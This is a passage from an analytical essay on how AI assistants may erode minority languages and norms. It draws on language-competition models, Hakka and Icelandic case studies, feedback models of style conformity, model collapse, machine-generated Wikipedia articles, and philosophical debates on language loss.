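The original model, by Abrams and Strogatz, has no bilingual speakers. *Dynamics of two languages competing on a network* (2021) repeats an objection by Mira and Paredes that this in effect assumes the two groups can hardly talk to each other. The assumption is especially a problem here, because bilingual people are the ones an assistant can draw away from a minority language. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but argued that most had until recently been separate monolingual groups with little contact.

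Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010), in *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, add a bilingual group to the original model. As the population renews itself, someone who speaks only X can be replaced by someone who speaks only Y or by someone who speaks both. The parameter *k* is the probability that the replacement is bilingual, which they interpret as the similarity of the two languages. When *k* is 0, the model is the same as the original.

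They ran this model from 10,000 random starting points for each of many combinations of *s* and *k*, keeping *a* at 1.31. Both languages could last only where a stable bilingual group remained. This required *k* to be above about 0.35, and higher still when the languages were very unequal in status. Near the boundaries, tiny differences decided the outcome. In one pair of runs, 15 percent of people spoke only Y at the start. Y died out when 1 percent were initially bilingual and survived when 2 percent were.

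For Galician, which competes with Castilian Spanish in north-western Spain, the fitted values were 0.26 for status and 0.80 for *k*. These values imply that Galician will eventually disappear, but that about half the population will still be bilingual at the end of this century. They are also close to values at which a bilingual group would persist indefinitely, so a small gain in status might save the language.

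Other changes to the original model can let both languages last. In *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (2024), people adopt a language only once enough others speak it. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) notes that even the original equation allows coexistence when *a* is below 1, but that the historical data consistently gave higher values. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), however, describes an extension in which the weaker language dies unless someone intervenes when its speakers become too few.

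All these models count speakers but ignore how much each one uses the language. A woman who uses Galician all day and a man who uses it only with his grandmother both count as bilingual, so a language could fall out of use in most settings before the numbers changed. The man would then lose his last reason to speak it when his grandmother died. Assistants would probably do their damage earlier, while people are using the language in fewer settings, and the models leave that stage out.

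### Predictions about Hakka

Chang's framework deals with domains and describes four ways AI could weaken a minority language. The first is unequal coverage of languages, and of varieties within them, in the data and tests that developers use. The second, "functional exclusion", occurs when people can't complete a task properly in the language. The third is editing that removes distinctive features. The fourth is feedback, in which reduced use of the language leaves less material for later models. Chang does not assume they happen in this order, or that every language goes through all of them.

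The framework leads to eight propositions that researchers could test. The main predictions are:

- The more unequal the coverage, the larger the gaps in performance will be.
- People who are able and willing to use Hakka will switch to Mandarin more often if the assistant handles their task worse in Hakka, even after allowing for their fluency, the demands of the task and their earlier preferences.
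- AI rewriting will remove dialect features while keeping the meaning, and systems built on more varied local material will remove fewer.
- Such systems will also be associated with more completed tasks and more new writing in Hakka, within limits set by users' abilities and by institutions.

The remaining propositions concern later training data and the community's authority over how systems represent it.

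Chang offers no estimates, but this second route to erosion depends on the prediction about switching. Counting switches is not enough to test that prediction, because bilingual people also change languages for a joke, for emphasis or to suit the topic, and only the extra switching caused by poor service is relevant. Researchers could randomly assign Hakka speakers to the best available Hakka assistant or a deliberately weaker one, and see which language they were using a month later. Daepp and Slaughter suggest the cheaper method of watching what happens when a company releases a model that is suddenly better in a particular language.

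Any effect of AI assistants on Hakka would come on top of a decline that began long before chatbots. Chang cites surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 in which Wang and Peng linked the break between generations of Hakka speakers to television, migration away from Hakka towns and marriage to non-Hakka partners. A further fall in the number of speakers would therefore be weak evidence of an AI effect unless researchers could separate that effect from these older causes.

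### English in Icelandic childhoods

The closest measured case is Iceland, where children encounter English more through games and videos than through neighbours. Icelandic is a majority language with a state, schools and a long literary tradition, but only about 400,000 people live in the country. In *Íslenska aðferðin* ("The Icelandic Method"), the Government of Iceland writes that digital media and games put children in a largely English-language environment.

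In *Contact without Contact*, Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues measured children's exposure to English by surveying the families of 724 children aged 3 to 12 in 2017 and 2018, then interviewing and testing 106 of the children. Parents reported that English made up an average of 14 percent of the language their children heard, read or used in a day, or about 90 minutes. The share ranged from zero to 52 percent, so the government's description fits some children much better than others.

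Children who had more contact with English knew more English words, with no measurable difference in their Icelandic vocabulary. Children who used phones and tablets more knew slightly fewer Icelandic words, whatever the language on the screen, but their parents' education mattered much more. Time spent on English also did not seem to reduce time spent on Icelandic. Parents who reported more minutes of one language tended to report more of the other, although some parents may give higher estimates for everything.

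A later article from the same project, *Language acquisition in the digital age* (2021), found no large effect on Icelandic. It did find a few possible signs of influence, including changes in the use of the subjunctive (a verb form for wishes, doubts and reported speech) and shorter sentences with less varied vocabulary.

Like the Albanian evidence, this result is reassuring about exposure, but the children mostly listened and read, whereas people using an assistant also have to write or speak. Guðmundsdóttir, Rögnvaldsson and Sigurjónsdóttir (2020) found that in older age groups, the two best predictors of how much English people used were playing interactive computer games and having a positive attitude towards English. People aged 13 to 15 were the most likely to speak and write it. A teenager who discusses homework with an assistant in English is more like these gamers than like a six-year-old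 watching cartoons.

No comparable study covers the years since assistants became common. Steingrímsson (2026), in *Að PISA upp í vindinn*, reports that only 56 percent of Icelandic pupils reached a basic level of reading in the latest PISA survey, an international test of 15-year-olds, and that the results were said to be the country's worst so far. English on screens is one possible cause, but so are changes in teaching, immigration and the time children spend on phones. A minority language would have less protection than Icelandic. Hakka-speaking children already get Mandarin at school and from most of their friends, so an assistant in Mandarin would cut into a much smaller amount of time spent in Hakka.

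### Making a small language more useful

A good Hakka assistant would remove one reason people switch. The man in Taiwan could explain the sale aloud in Hakka, get a formal Mandarin letter for the land office, and have the office's reply explained to his great-uncle in Hakka. His niece, who understands Hakka but is embarrassed to speak it, could practise without anyone laughing at her accent. A teacher could translate a Mandarin science worksheet into Hakka in an evening, and someone who speaks Hakka but has never written it could publish a family history in it.

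Small communities have seldom been able to pay for textbooks, dictionaries, subtitles and software, which cost nearly as much to make for 50,000 people as for 50 million. Commercial publishers therefore ignore small markets. A general-purpose model spreads much of the cost across all its languages. Misra and colleagues argue that no technique can replace good data in the language itself, but what a model learns from one language can partly help with another. Bush and colleagues cite research in which adding text from other languages improved a model's performance in a low-resource language as much as adding up to a third more text in that language would have. The gain was larger when the added languages had similar grammar.

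In the Abrams-Strogatz model, such tools would raise *s*, and they might also raise *k* if parents who want their children to succeed in Mandarin no longer feel they must choose between the two languages. Some communities may be able to develop these tools quickly. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), which examines AI resources for 6,003 languages, identifies communities that have the capacity to develop language technology but have not fully used it.

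Governments have begun to plan for this. In October 2026, a group appointed by Iceland's government made 69 proposals on AI, some of them about Icelandic language technology, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026). A proposed plan for the Faroe Islands contains 14 measures for 2027 to 2030, including AI in Faroese, but still needs funding, according to All Things Nordic's *Faroe Islands Put Their Language at the Heart of a New National AI Strategy* (2026).

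Evidence that people use such tools is much scarcer than plans to build them. Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, announced in November 2025 that Málstaður, its set of Icelandic language tools, had passed 20,000 users. That is about one user for every 20 people in the country, which is a lot for a specialized product. But the figure is the company's own, and it does not measure how often people use the tools or whether they write more Icelandic as a result. Many users probably needed to write in Icelandic anyway, for school or work. Málstaður may therefore help Icelandic keep the domains it already has, which is easier than winning back one that another language has taken.

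The students in Curaçao and Aruba provide a little evidence of the harder kind. Most of them thought of AI as something to use in English, yet some wrote in Papiamentu when the conversation was about food and the chatbot could follow them. They did so for five minutes, after researchers had told them they could use any language. Researchers would have to see which language the students typed in at home the following month to find out whether a habit had formed.

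If people always use whichever language works best, improving an assistant in a small language will hardly ever be enough to keep its speakers from switching, because assistants will improve in English and Mandarin too. If people stay with their own language once it works well enough, many more communities could have an assistant they would use in their own language. The Copilot data support the second possibility, since Europeans who knew English often wrote in other languages in which models did well. But most of those languages are used in government, schools and newspapers, and their speakers may be used to doing everything in them.

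Even if everyone used a Hakka assistant, the language could still fail to pass to the next generation. Poor machine-generated text could also degrade the material that learners and later tools rely on. Chang does not expect AI to replace families in passing on the language, and a child who can ask a phone for help in Hakka still needs a reason to speak it with someone. The niece's practice would matter most if she then called her great-uncle and spoke Hakka with him.

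## How effects build up when models learn from their users

If writing that an assistant has edited becomes training data, the next model may use the assistant's phrasing a little more than the last one did. Its users may then pick up more of that phrasing.

Only some of the writing that assistants influence becomes training data for later models. Developers can easily collect web pages and posts, but a message to a great-uncle reaches them only if they train on users' private conversations. An assistant may therefore change how a family makes requests without ever being trained on the family's messages.

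In the most fully developed mathematical account, sharing one assistant does more to make people's writing alike than retraining that assistant on what they write.

### Writers, assistants and their equations

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, by Suhas Thejaswi, Juhi Kulshreshta and Lutz Oettershagen, describes a style by how often a writer uses each of several forms. With a single form, such as opening a request with an apology, a style is just one percentage. In each round of using the assistant, a writer's style moves part of the way towards a target:

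new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

The preferred style is the writer's own taste, and it never changes. λ (lambda) measures conformity, from 0 for a writer who ignores the model to 1 for one who copies it completely. α (alpha) sets the speed of adjustment. If developers retrain the model on its users' text, the model changes as well:

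new model = β × old model + (1 − β) × average style of the writers

Here β is the share of the old model that remains after retraining, and is unrelated to the β in preference tuning. The average gives more weight to people who contribute more text.

If everyone shares a fixed model, each writer ends up at their target style. Writers become more alike, but differences remain unless everyone has the same target, as when everyone copies the model completely. If developers keep retraining the shared model, it shifts until it reaches an average of its users' preferred styles. If each user has a personalized model that developers retrain partly on that user's writing, both the writers and their assistants can stay different from one another indefinitely.

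For two writers who conform equally to a shared model, the result is simple:

final difference = (1 − λ) × difference between their preferred styles

The model's style cancels out of the difference between the two targets because both contain the same amount of it. Retraining therefore moves the common norm, and everyone with it, but leaves writers exactly as far apart as a fixed model would.

### When a minority writes 5 percent of the text

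Suppose a majority writes 95 percent of the text and opens 10 percent of its requests with an apology. A minority writes the other 5 percent and apologizes in 90 percent of its requests. Everyone conforms by half (λ = 0.5), and developers retrain the model on everyone's text. The model settles at:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 percent

The minority falls 38 points, from 90 percent to 52, and the majority rises 2 points, from 10 percent to 12. Each group has moved halfway to 14 percent, so the gap between them has halved from 80 points to 40.

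This can happen quickly. If the model starts at 14 percent and people move a fifth of the way to their target each round (α = 0.2), the minority is at 82 percent after one round, 64 percent after five and 56 percent after ten.

The outcome depends on the kind of assistant and on who conforms most. The table gives the final percentages:

| Assistant | Assistant's use of the form | Minority | Majority | Gap |
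|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed, never apologizes | 0 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Shared and retrained | 14 | 52 | 12 | 40 |
| Shared and retrained, minority conforms more | 12 | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| Personalized | 52 for the minority, 12 for the majority | 71 | 11 | 60 |

In the first two rows, retraining actually helps the minority, because a model that never apologized learns from its users to do so occasionally.

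In the third row, the majority conforms by 0.2 and the minority by 0.6. Unequal conformity is plausible, since the Indians in Gao and colleagues' experiment took a much larger share of their text from the AI than the Americans did. People who conform more put less of their own style into the training text, so the minority's influence on the final model drops from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Retraining narrows the gap only slightly here. The minority ends at 43 percent, and would have ended at 44 percent if the model had stayed fixed at 14 percent. Nearly all of the extra loss comes from the minority's greater conformity.

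The last row again assumes equal conformity, this time with two thirds of each assistant's feedback coming from its own user. If all of it did, everyone would eventually return to their preferred style.

Thejaswi and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 writers, ten forms and randomly chosen levels of conformity. Diversity started at about 0.175 on their scale and ended lowest with the shared, retrained model. After 200 rounds, it was 0.057 when the assistants learned only from the whole group and 0.171 when each learned only from its own user. Because the personalized assistants all started out identical, diversity under them fell below its final level within about five rounds, then partly recovered. A study that measured writers soon after they began using such assistants could therefore overstate the lasting loss.

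### The price of monoculture

So far, λ has been a fixed habit. Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose it by weighing three things: the reward for writing close to the norm (*b*), the cost of abandoning their own style (*c*) and the value of standing out from other writers (θ, theta). If all writers have the same values, each does best by choosing:

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The group as a whole would do best with:

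λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

In both formulas, λ is 0 if the numerator is negative. θ counts twice for the group because contrast benefits both sides. A writer who keeps an unusual style also makes others more distinctive, but doesn't benefit from that effect on others.

Suppose *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and θ = 1. Each writer conforms by half, though the group would be better off if nobody conformed. The *price of monoculture* is the diversity under the group's best choice divided by the diversity when writers choose for themselves. Diversity is measured using squared distances between styles, so halving the distances leaves a quarter of the diversity, and the price is 4. This happens even though no one has made a mistake. A writer who refuses to conform is still worse off, because everyone else has moved towards the norm and there is less variety to stand out in.

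If nobody values distinctiveness (θ = 0), the two formulas agree (both give two thirds in this example), the price is 1, and conforming is just useful standardization. So the argument that people conform too much holds only if they actually value one another's differences.

It also fits individual authors better than minorities. The formulas assume that writers differ from the norm in unrelated ways, but members of a minority differ from it in similar ways. The paper's appendix shows that the result can reverse when they do. If two people share a style and one has already conformed more than the other, further conformity by the first makes the second stand out more, which counts as a benefit.

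For a Hakka family, the reverse would be true. Sending an aunt to sound out the great-uncle works only if he understands why she has come, so the custom becomes less useful as more relatives drop it. Conforming probably does harm a minority in a way that its members don't each take into account, but the harm comes from losing shared customs rather than contrast.

### Children, conversation and customs

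The equations hold preferred styles constant, which is reasonable for an adult over a few years but not for a community over several generations. If children instead grow up preferring whatever their parents actually do, the first generation of the minority in the basic example settles at 52 percent, the second at 33 and the third at about 24, while the majority stays between 12 and 14. The gap halves with each generation, so the loss continues until the two groups are the same, rather than stopping as it does when preferences are fixed.

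The writers in the model also don't talk to each other. Thejaswi et al. acknowledge that colleagues, reading and other media also shape how people write. Conversation could protect a minority's norms if its members mostly deal with one another and notice when someone is abrupt. But it could also spread the assistant's style to relatives who have never used an assistant.

The equations describe style, and customs may not change in the same way. People can apologize in half of their messages, but if a family sends an aunt only half the time, the great-uncle may take offence the other half. Such a custom might hold for years and then collapse once enough relatives ignore it.

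The 14 percent figure is optimistic because preference tuning can push a model's answers towards what most raters prefer, even if retraining gives the model the right average. An assistant that never apologized would take the minority down to 45 percent, as in the first row of the table.

A minority may also write less over time, as its members switch to the majority language. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang adds that schools or public bodies may reuse standardized AI text, which would make later material in Hakka less varied. Chang treats the effect on a community's own habits as unproven, and notes that human correction or new collections of text could interrupt either process. In the worked example, cutting the minority's share of the text from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers its final figure only from 52 to 50, because the minority had little influence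 on the model to begin with. Having less text would do more harm to the assistant's command of Hakka, which the equations do not cover.

No one has measured α or λ for a real community. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for a similar loop in people's beliefs, using WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. This fits a loop, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks. Even if the new model caused the fall by affecting its users, that wouldn't establish that earlier users' text had shaped the model.

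### What models lose when they train on their own text

A real model also does not reproduce the average of its training text exactly. Suppose a phrase appears in one passage out of 50,000. If a model that has learned this frequency writes 50,000 new passages, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a successor trained on those passages would have no example of it to learn from. Over many rounds, rare forms disappear and common ones take their place, which researchers call *model collapse*.

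Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) observed which forms disappear first in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They had Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when a text uses many constructions about equally often and low when a few dominate. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of English constructions kept 32 percent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent.

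Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Anna who called", lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Expressions of respect also depend on context, so they may disappear early too, although the experiment did not test them. Irregular English verb forms fell by 42.7 percent, and "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation. Verbs became more regular in German and Turkish too.

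*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports a related pattern in which surface markers multiply while deeper grammatical structure is lost. Text can therefore still look distinctive after losing much of its grammar.

The opinions a model expresses can drift as well. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which argues that model collapse threatens small communities, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers started from a politically balanced set of American news, but after they repeatedly retrained the model on its own output, it came to favour right-leaning media.

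These experiments are much harsher than ordinary development because Guo and colleagues trained each generation's fresh copy only on machine-written passages, whereas developers usually add new text to their existing human text. According to Jarvis and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that the most dramatic collapses result from replacing all the data at each step, and that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Other work finds that models stabilize after some generations.

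That reassurance depends on a large stock of human text, which small languages lack. Jarvis and colleagues expect machine-written text to make up a larger share of the material in these languages, because generating text has become cheap everywhere while collecting human text remains expensive. They also note that users usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so a small language won't vanish just because the model would seldom use it unprompted.

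Jarvis and colleagues' own test is too weak to settle the matter, and they call its result preliminary. They measured how predictable sentences in several languages were to GPT-2, then added text generated by the model. Predictability shifted most for the less common languages, with Swedish and Polish affected worst. But GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, neither Swedish nor Polish is a small language online, and the paper gives two different figures for the amount of text added.

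Filtering out bad text slows the loss. When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70 percent of passages that a larger model rated most informative, consistent and easy to summarize, irregular verb forms fell by 15.3 percent instead of 42.7 percent. But a filter can remove forms that a minority wants to keep. Jarvis and colleagues describe a widely used collection of web text whose makers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words. This also removed writing in which minorities had reclaimed some of those words. A program that detects machine-written text could likewise wrongly flag unusual human writing as errors.

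### Machine-made articles in small Wikipedias

Machine-made text is already common on Wikipedia, one of the main sources of training material for small languages. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and for many of them developers can find little other text to collect.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia is the clearest case of failure. Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast, took over its management around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, MIT Technology Review, September 2025). Wikimedia's Language Committee later accepted a proposal to close the edition, explaining in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine translation had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and is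 an official language, but in two decades only one or two Greenlanders had contributed. The edition therefore lacked writers before AI added to its problems.

Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40 and 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that over two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained text made this way. These figures are estimates by volunteers and journalists, but a more systematic count also found a great deal of automation in one African language.

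*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles for signs that a bot or the site's translation tool had produced them. It found them in 13.3 percent of the articles overall and 41.5 percent of the Swahili ones, compared with 7 percent or less in most European editions. The count includes translations that a person has carefully corrected and misses machine text that someone simply pasted in. Excluding the flagged articles hardly changed how much the editions differed in their treatment of religion, so automation had not yet made that treatment noticeably more alike.

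Wikipedia had automated articles before ChatGPT. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that the Wikipedias in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, contain millions of them. Mistakes from newer tools can be harder to spot because the sentences read well. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors have restricted some paid translators whose AI-assisted articles contained swapped sources or added claims with no source.

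Bad Wikipedia articles can make the next model worse. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use on messy web text. The filters removed a large share of the text, including passages in the wrong language, repeated templates and many bot-written articles. Models trained on what remained mostly did as well as or better than models trained on everything, with the biggest improvements in the lowest-quality editions. A developer can therefore break this part of the loop by discarding bad text, though in a small language little may be left.

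Machine-drafted articles can also be useful. In *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*, the National Library of Wales describes adding about 1,000 AI-drafted articles to the Welsh Wikipedia. The library addressed editors' concerns and got their agreement before publishing the main batch, and people checked the texts. Almost every article needed small corrections, but the work took a fraction of the time needed to write them from scratch. Welsh had enough volunteer editors to object to the plan and agree on how to carry it out, but Greenlandic never did.

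## When a change of norms is a loss

The Welsh editors could decide for themselves what to do with machine-drafted articles. Most communities change without making such a decision, and their members may disagree about whether they have lost anything. Some of the Hakka family might be glad to stop sending an aunt to sound out the elders. Anyone who accuses AI assistants of eroding a community's norms therefore needs a way to tell wrongful erosion from ordinary change. Linguists have argued about this distinction in dying languages since the early 1990s, and political philosophers have asked which minority cultures deserve protection, and from whom.

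### A loss to everyone

Hale, Krauss and colleagues (1992), in *Endangered Languages*, warned linguists that most of the languages they study were disappearing. Michael Krauss calculated that, at the current rate, 90 percent of the world's languages would die or stop being learned by children within a century. By comparison, official lists at the time counted 7.4 percent of mammal species and 2.7 percent of bird species as endangered or threatened. Krauss thought the extinction of any language diminishes the world just as the extinction of a species does.

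Ken Hale's example was Damin, a special vocabulary that the Lardil, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, taught to men during initiation. It had fewer than 200 words, and in principle a man could learn it in a day. Its words were so abstract that, with ordinary Lardil grammar, they could express almost any idea. It replaced Lardil's 19 pronouns with two words, one for any group that includes the speaker and one for any group that doesn't. A Christian mission banned initiation in the early twentieth century, so younger men never learned Damin, and its last fluent user had died by the time Hale wrote.

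Outsiders would have valued Damin had they known about it, but it is harder to say what follows from its value. Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, points out that scientific interest is a reason to record a language thoroughly, which costs far less than keeping a community speaking it. Scientific interest would also favour languages with unusual grammar over those whose speakers most want to keep them. Languages change even when they thrive, which weakens the comparison some people make between a language and a great work of art. Chaucer's English has gone, and Davis asks whether anyone should weep for it. The comparison with species has problems too. Mufwene (1998), in *The Ecology of Language*, argues that linguists have done much less basic research on the life of a language than ecologists have done on species, and so are poorly prepared to recommend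 remedies.

Hale did not think that speakers have a duty to keep their language, even if its loss harms everyone. He wrote that the Lardil might have let Damin disappear anyway, and "That would have been their business." His objection was that they never had the chance to decide. So even this defence of diversity depends partly on who made the choice.

### Speakers who want to stop

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied the same year in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He praised the linguists' work but said their views would be out of place in some African countries where he had worked. Tanzania, for example, was trying to unite its people through Swahili and saw tribalism as a threat, so he thought it would be irresponsible to do anything that seemed to help preserve it. He also described a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers. His teenage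 sons understood Dahalo but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said this, because he was proud that they had been to school. Ladefoged asked what right he himself had to say that the man was wrong.

Nancy Dorian, who had spent decades recording Gaelic in Scottish fishing villages, answered in 1993. According to Kruijt and Turin (2017), she argued that endangered languages deserved sustained academic attention. She also pointed out that the father's satisfaction does not settle the matter, because later generations often regret what their parents gave up. Her fieldwork also casts doubt on how often parents decide to give up a language. In *Small-Language Fates and Prospects*, a review of her collected essays, Mondon (2015) describes two large families in which the older children spoke the ancestral language well and the younger ones did not. In the family that spoke Pennsylvania Dutch,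 a German dialect, the parents had decided to stop teaching it. The Gaelic-speaking parents had made no conscious decision, but their younger children still lost the language.

Bobaljik (1998), in *Visions and Realities*, accepts that many parents choose the majority language deliberately, but asks why they expect it to give their children a better life. Many Native American parents who raised their children in English had themselves been punished at boarding schools for speaking their own language. In Bobaljik's view, this earlier discrimination forced their decision. He adds that parents often think they must pick one language when they could keep both. In Pakistan, for example, most people speak Urdu, but fewer than one in ten have it as their mother tongue.

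Taken too far, Bobaljik's argument would mean that nobody ever freely gives up a language, since people nearly always have social or economic reasons for doing so. The Dahalo speaker wanted his sons to know things he did not, and it would be patronizing to tell him he was only responding to pressure. It is more useful to ask whether his sons could have gotten an education and still spoken Dahalo.

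Ladefoged's point about national unity may also have been truer in 1992 than now. Mous (2022), in *Tanzania and Kenya*, argues that Swahili has become so secure that Tanzania's 120 or so other languages no longer threaten unity. He notes that Somalia, Rwanda and Burundi have had ethnic conflict even though the people of each share a language. But like Ladefoged, Mous thinks speakers usually have good reasons for changing languages, and that they should decide, rather than linguists saddened by the loss.

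### Protection from outsiders and from one's own group

This debate overlooks disagreement within a community. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), separates what a group may ask of outsiders from what it may impose on its own members. He values cultures because people need one to make choices. A culture supplies the options and gives them meaning. A minority can lose its culture because the majority outvotes or outbids it, a disadvantage its members did not choose. Kymlicka therefore supports "external protections" such as language rights and reserved land. He rejects "internal restrictions", by which a group limits its members' basic liberties. One of his examples is a Pueblo community in the United States that denied housing benefits to members who had become Protestants.

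On this view, a community that asks a company to support its language wants an external protection. If it asked the company to stop the assistant from telling women about divorce law, it would be asking for an internal restriction.

Kymlicka also distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a given time. When Quebec became secular, its French speakers made the change through their own institutions, and their culture survived. It would have been different if English speakers had taken over those institutions. The distinction is harder to apply to a community like the Hakka family's, where no parliament or school board debates how to approach an elder and customs can disappear gradually through private conversations.

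Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, thought Kymlicka's safeguard was too weak. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she argued that most cultures, to varying degrees, help men control women, and that much of this control happens at home. A group can respect every formal liberty and still teach its daughters to obey. Protecting the group may then strengthen the men who speak for it. As an example, she described how France had quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives, apparently out of respect for their culture. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women said polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in France.

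Okin concluded that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed to treat them as equals. She allowed that other considerations, such as the need to protect a language, could weigh against this. She also wanted younger women to take part whenever a state negotiates with a minority, because older women often help enforce its rules. Kymlicka agreed in reply about restrictions within the family, so the two mainly differ over how often protecting a group hurts its weaker members. Neither thinks a custom deserves protection merely because it belongs to a minority.

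### Paying for a common language

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends the spread of a majority language more directly than Ladefoged did. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), he argues that English is spreading largely because people with different native languages tend to choose the language in which the weakest speaker present is most competent. Each such conversation gives everyone more practice in that language and more reason to learn it. By the same rule, the man in Taiwan uses a language other than Hakka with the assistant because its Hakka is poor.

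Van Parijs welcomes a common language because it lets ordinary people, not just an elite, argue and organize across borders. He would even speed up its spread by subtitling films instead of dubbing them. But he thinks the present arrangement is unfair because native English speakers benefit from other people's years of study without helping to pay for it. In his view, people should share the cost in proportion to what they gain.

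Suppose 1,000 people learn the language of 9,000 others, and the gain is the number of new people each person can talk to. Each learner gains 9,000 and each native speaker gains 1,000, so the totals are equal:

1,000 × 9,000 = 9,000 × 1,000 = 9 million

The native speakers should therefore pay half the cost of the lessons. At present they usually pay nothing.

This compensates people for learning a language, not for losing one, and no payment would give a grandmother back her conversations with her grandchildren. Van Parijs would let each community make its own language the language of schools and government in its territory, so that a common language doesn't humiliate speakers of other languages. That would protect Icelandic better than Hakka, because many Hakka speakers live among people who speak Mandarin.

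### Testing two changes

These arguments suggest four questions about a change: whether people chose it with real alternatives, who within the group gains and loses, whether the group could reverse it, and whether one outside party set its direction. The answers can differ widely between cases. In one case, women in Indian villages come to accept wife-beating in fewer situations after cable television arrives. The replication weakened the evidence for this, but this example assumes it was true of some women. In another, a family stops writing its language, and later stops speaking it, because its phones, school software and AI assistant do not support it.

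Cable television showed the women an alternative that few of them had seen. Nobody had to watch, and those who did could keep the old norm. Women had accepted the old norm less freely than the new one, since a woman with no income and nowhere else to live has hardly chosen freely to think a beating acceptable. The family also chooses to use the majority language each time, but its only alternative is a worse service or none. If the family would have switched anyway, though, the lack of support for its own language did not cause the loss.

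Mous is hopeful about phones because people can text in a local language as easily as in Swahili or English, and often ignore spelling rules when they do. Supporting a local language is harder for an assistant, because it has to interpret the message as well as deliver it.

In the villages, women gain safety, while husbands and in-laws lose some authority. A researcher who asked only the elders might record the change as erosion. The gains may also have missed the women who needed them most, since those without schooling showed no change. In the family, the parents save time, the grandparents lose conversations, and the children lose a language before they are old enough to have an opinion about it. Davis quotes a sceptic, Krishnan, who notes that languages can also preserve gender hierarchies in their pronouns and caste distinctions in their polite forms. People whom those forms rank lowest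 may prefer a language without them and be glad to see their own go.

The two cases differ most in how easily people could go back. A village could return to its old attitudes within a few years, whereas a family that has raised one generation without its language can't recover it just by changing its mind. According to Mous, by the time speakers regret a shift, it is usually too late to reverse it. The Yaaku, a small group in Kenya, gave up their language while trying to become Maasai, but the Maasai never fully accepted them. They now want it back, partly because a separate identity would help them claim their forest. Mous found four elderly people who were still more or less fluent. The Mbugu of Tanzania, who had also shifted, built a separate vocabulary from remembered words, borrowings and deliberately altered words, and used it with the grammar of their new language. Hebrew shows that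 a fuller revival is possible, but it had extensive written records and a people determined to speak it.

Permanence alone doesn't make a change wrong, however. Hardly anyone wishes that the end of foot-binding in China were easier to undo. But permanence is a reason to be careful before a change happens, especially when the people who will live with it are still children.

Who set the direction matters less than one might expect. City producers gave the serials a recognizable outlook, even if no single company controlled what villagers watched. The software companies may have had no opinion about the family's language and just thought the market too small. Neglect can end a language as surely as hostility can, so it seems backwards to judge the serials more harshly than the software, as we would if erosion were wrongful only when an outsider meant to cause it.

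Outside direction is more worrying when it affects many communities at once. If a few similar models advise all of them, a mistaken idea about family life could spread everywhere, and no community would be left with an alternative that the others could learn from. A change that is good for one village can therefore still contribute to a harmful loss of alternatives across communities.

### When the answers conflict

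Krauss called television "cultural nerve gas", and for many languages he may have been right. But some changes do no harm, as when a woman stops believing that her husband has the right to beat her. Nor do people always choose the changes that affect them. If a family's language is lost because the parents preferred software that worked, the grandchildren did not choose that loss.

Both kinds of change can happen to the same person. Suppose a woman whose language the assistant handles badly asks it, in the majority language, what she can do about a violent husband. She may get advice that nobody in her village would give her, but she may also stop using her own language for such questions. Withholding the advice to protect the language would be indefensible. Giving her the same advice in her own language would avoid the conflict.

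Where a conflict can't be avoided, the most important considerations are probably whether people had real alternatives and what happened to the least powerful among them. A change that is permanent or was directed from outside deserves closer scrutiny, but neither fact shows that it was wrong. This ranking puts a woman's safety above her husband's authority, which some elders would reject, but no test of erosion can be neutral on such questions. Ladefoged's warning still applies to outsiders who take a position, so they should at least ask the women before deciding what counts as a gain for them.

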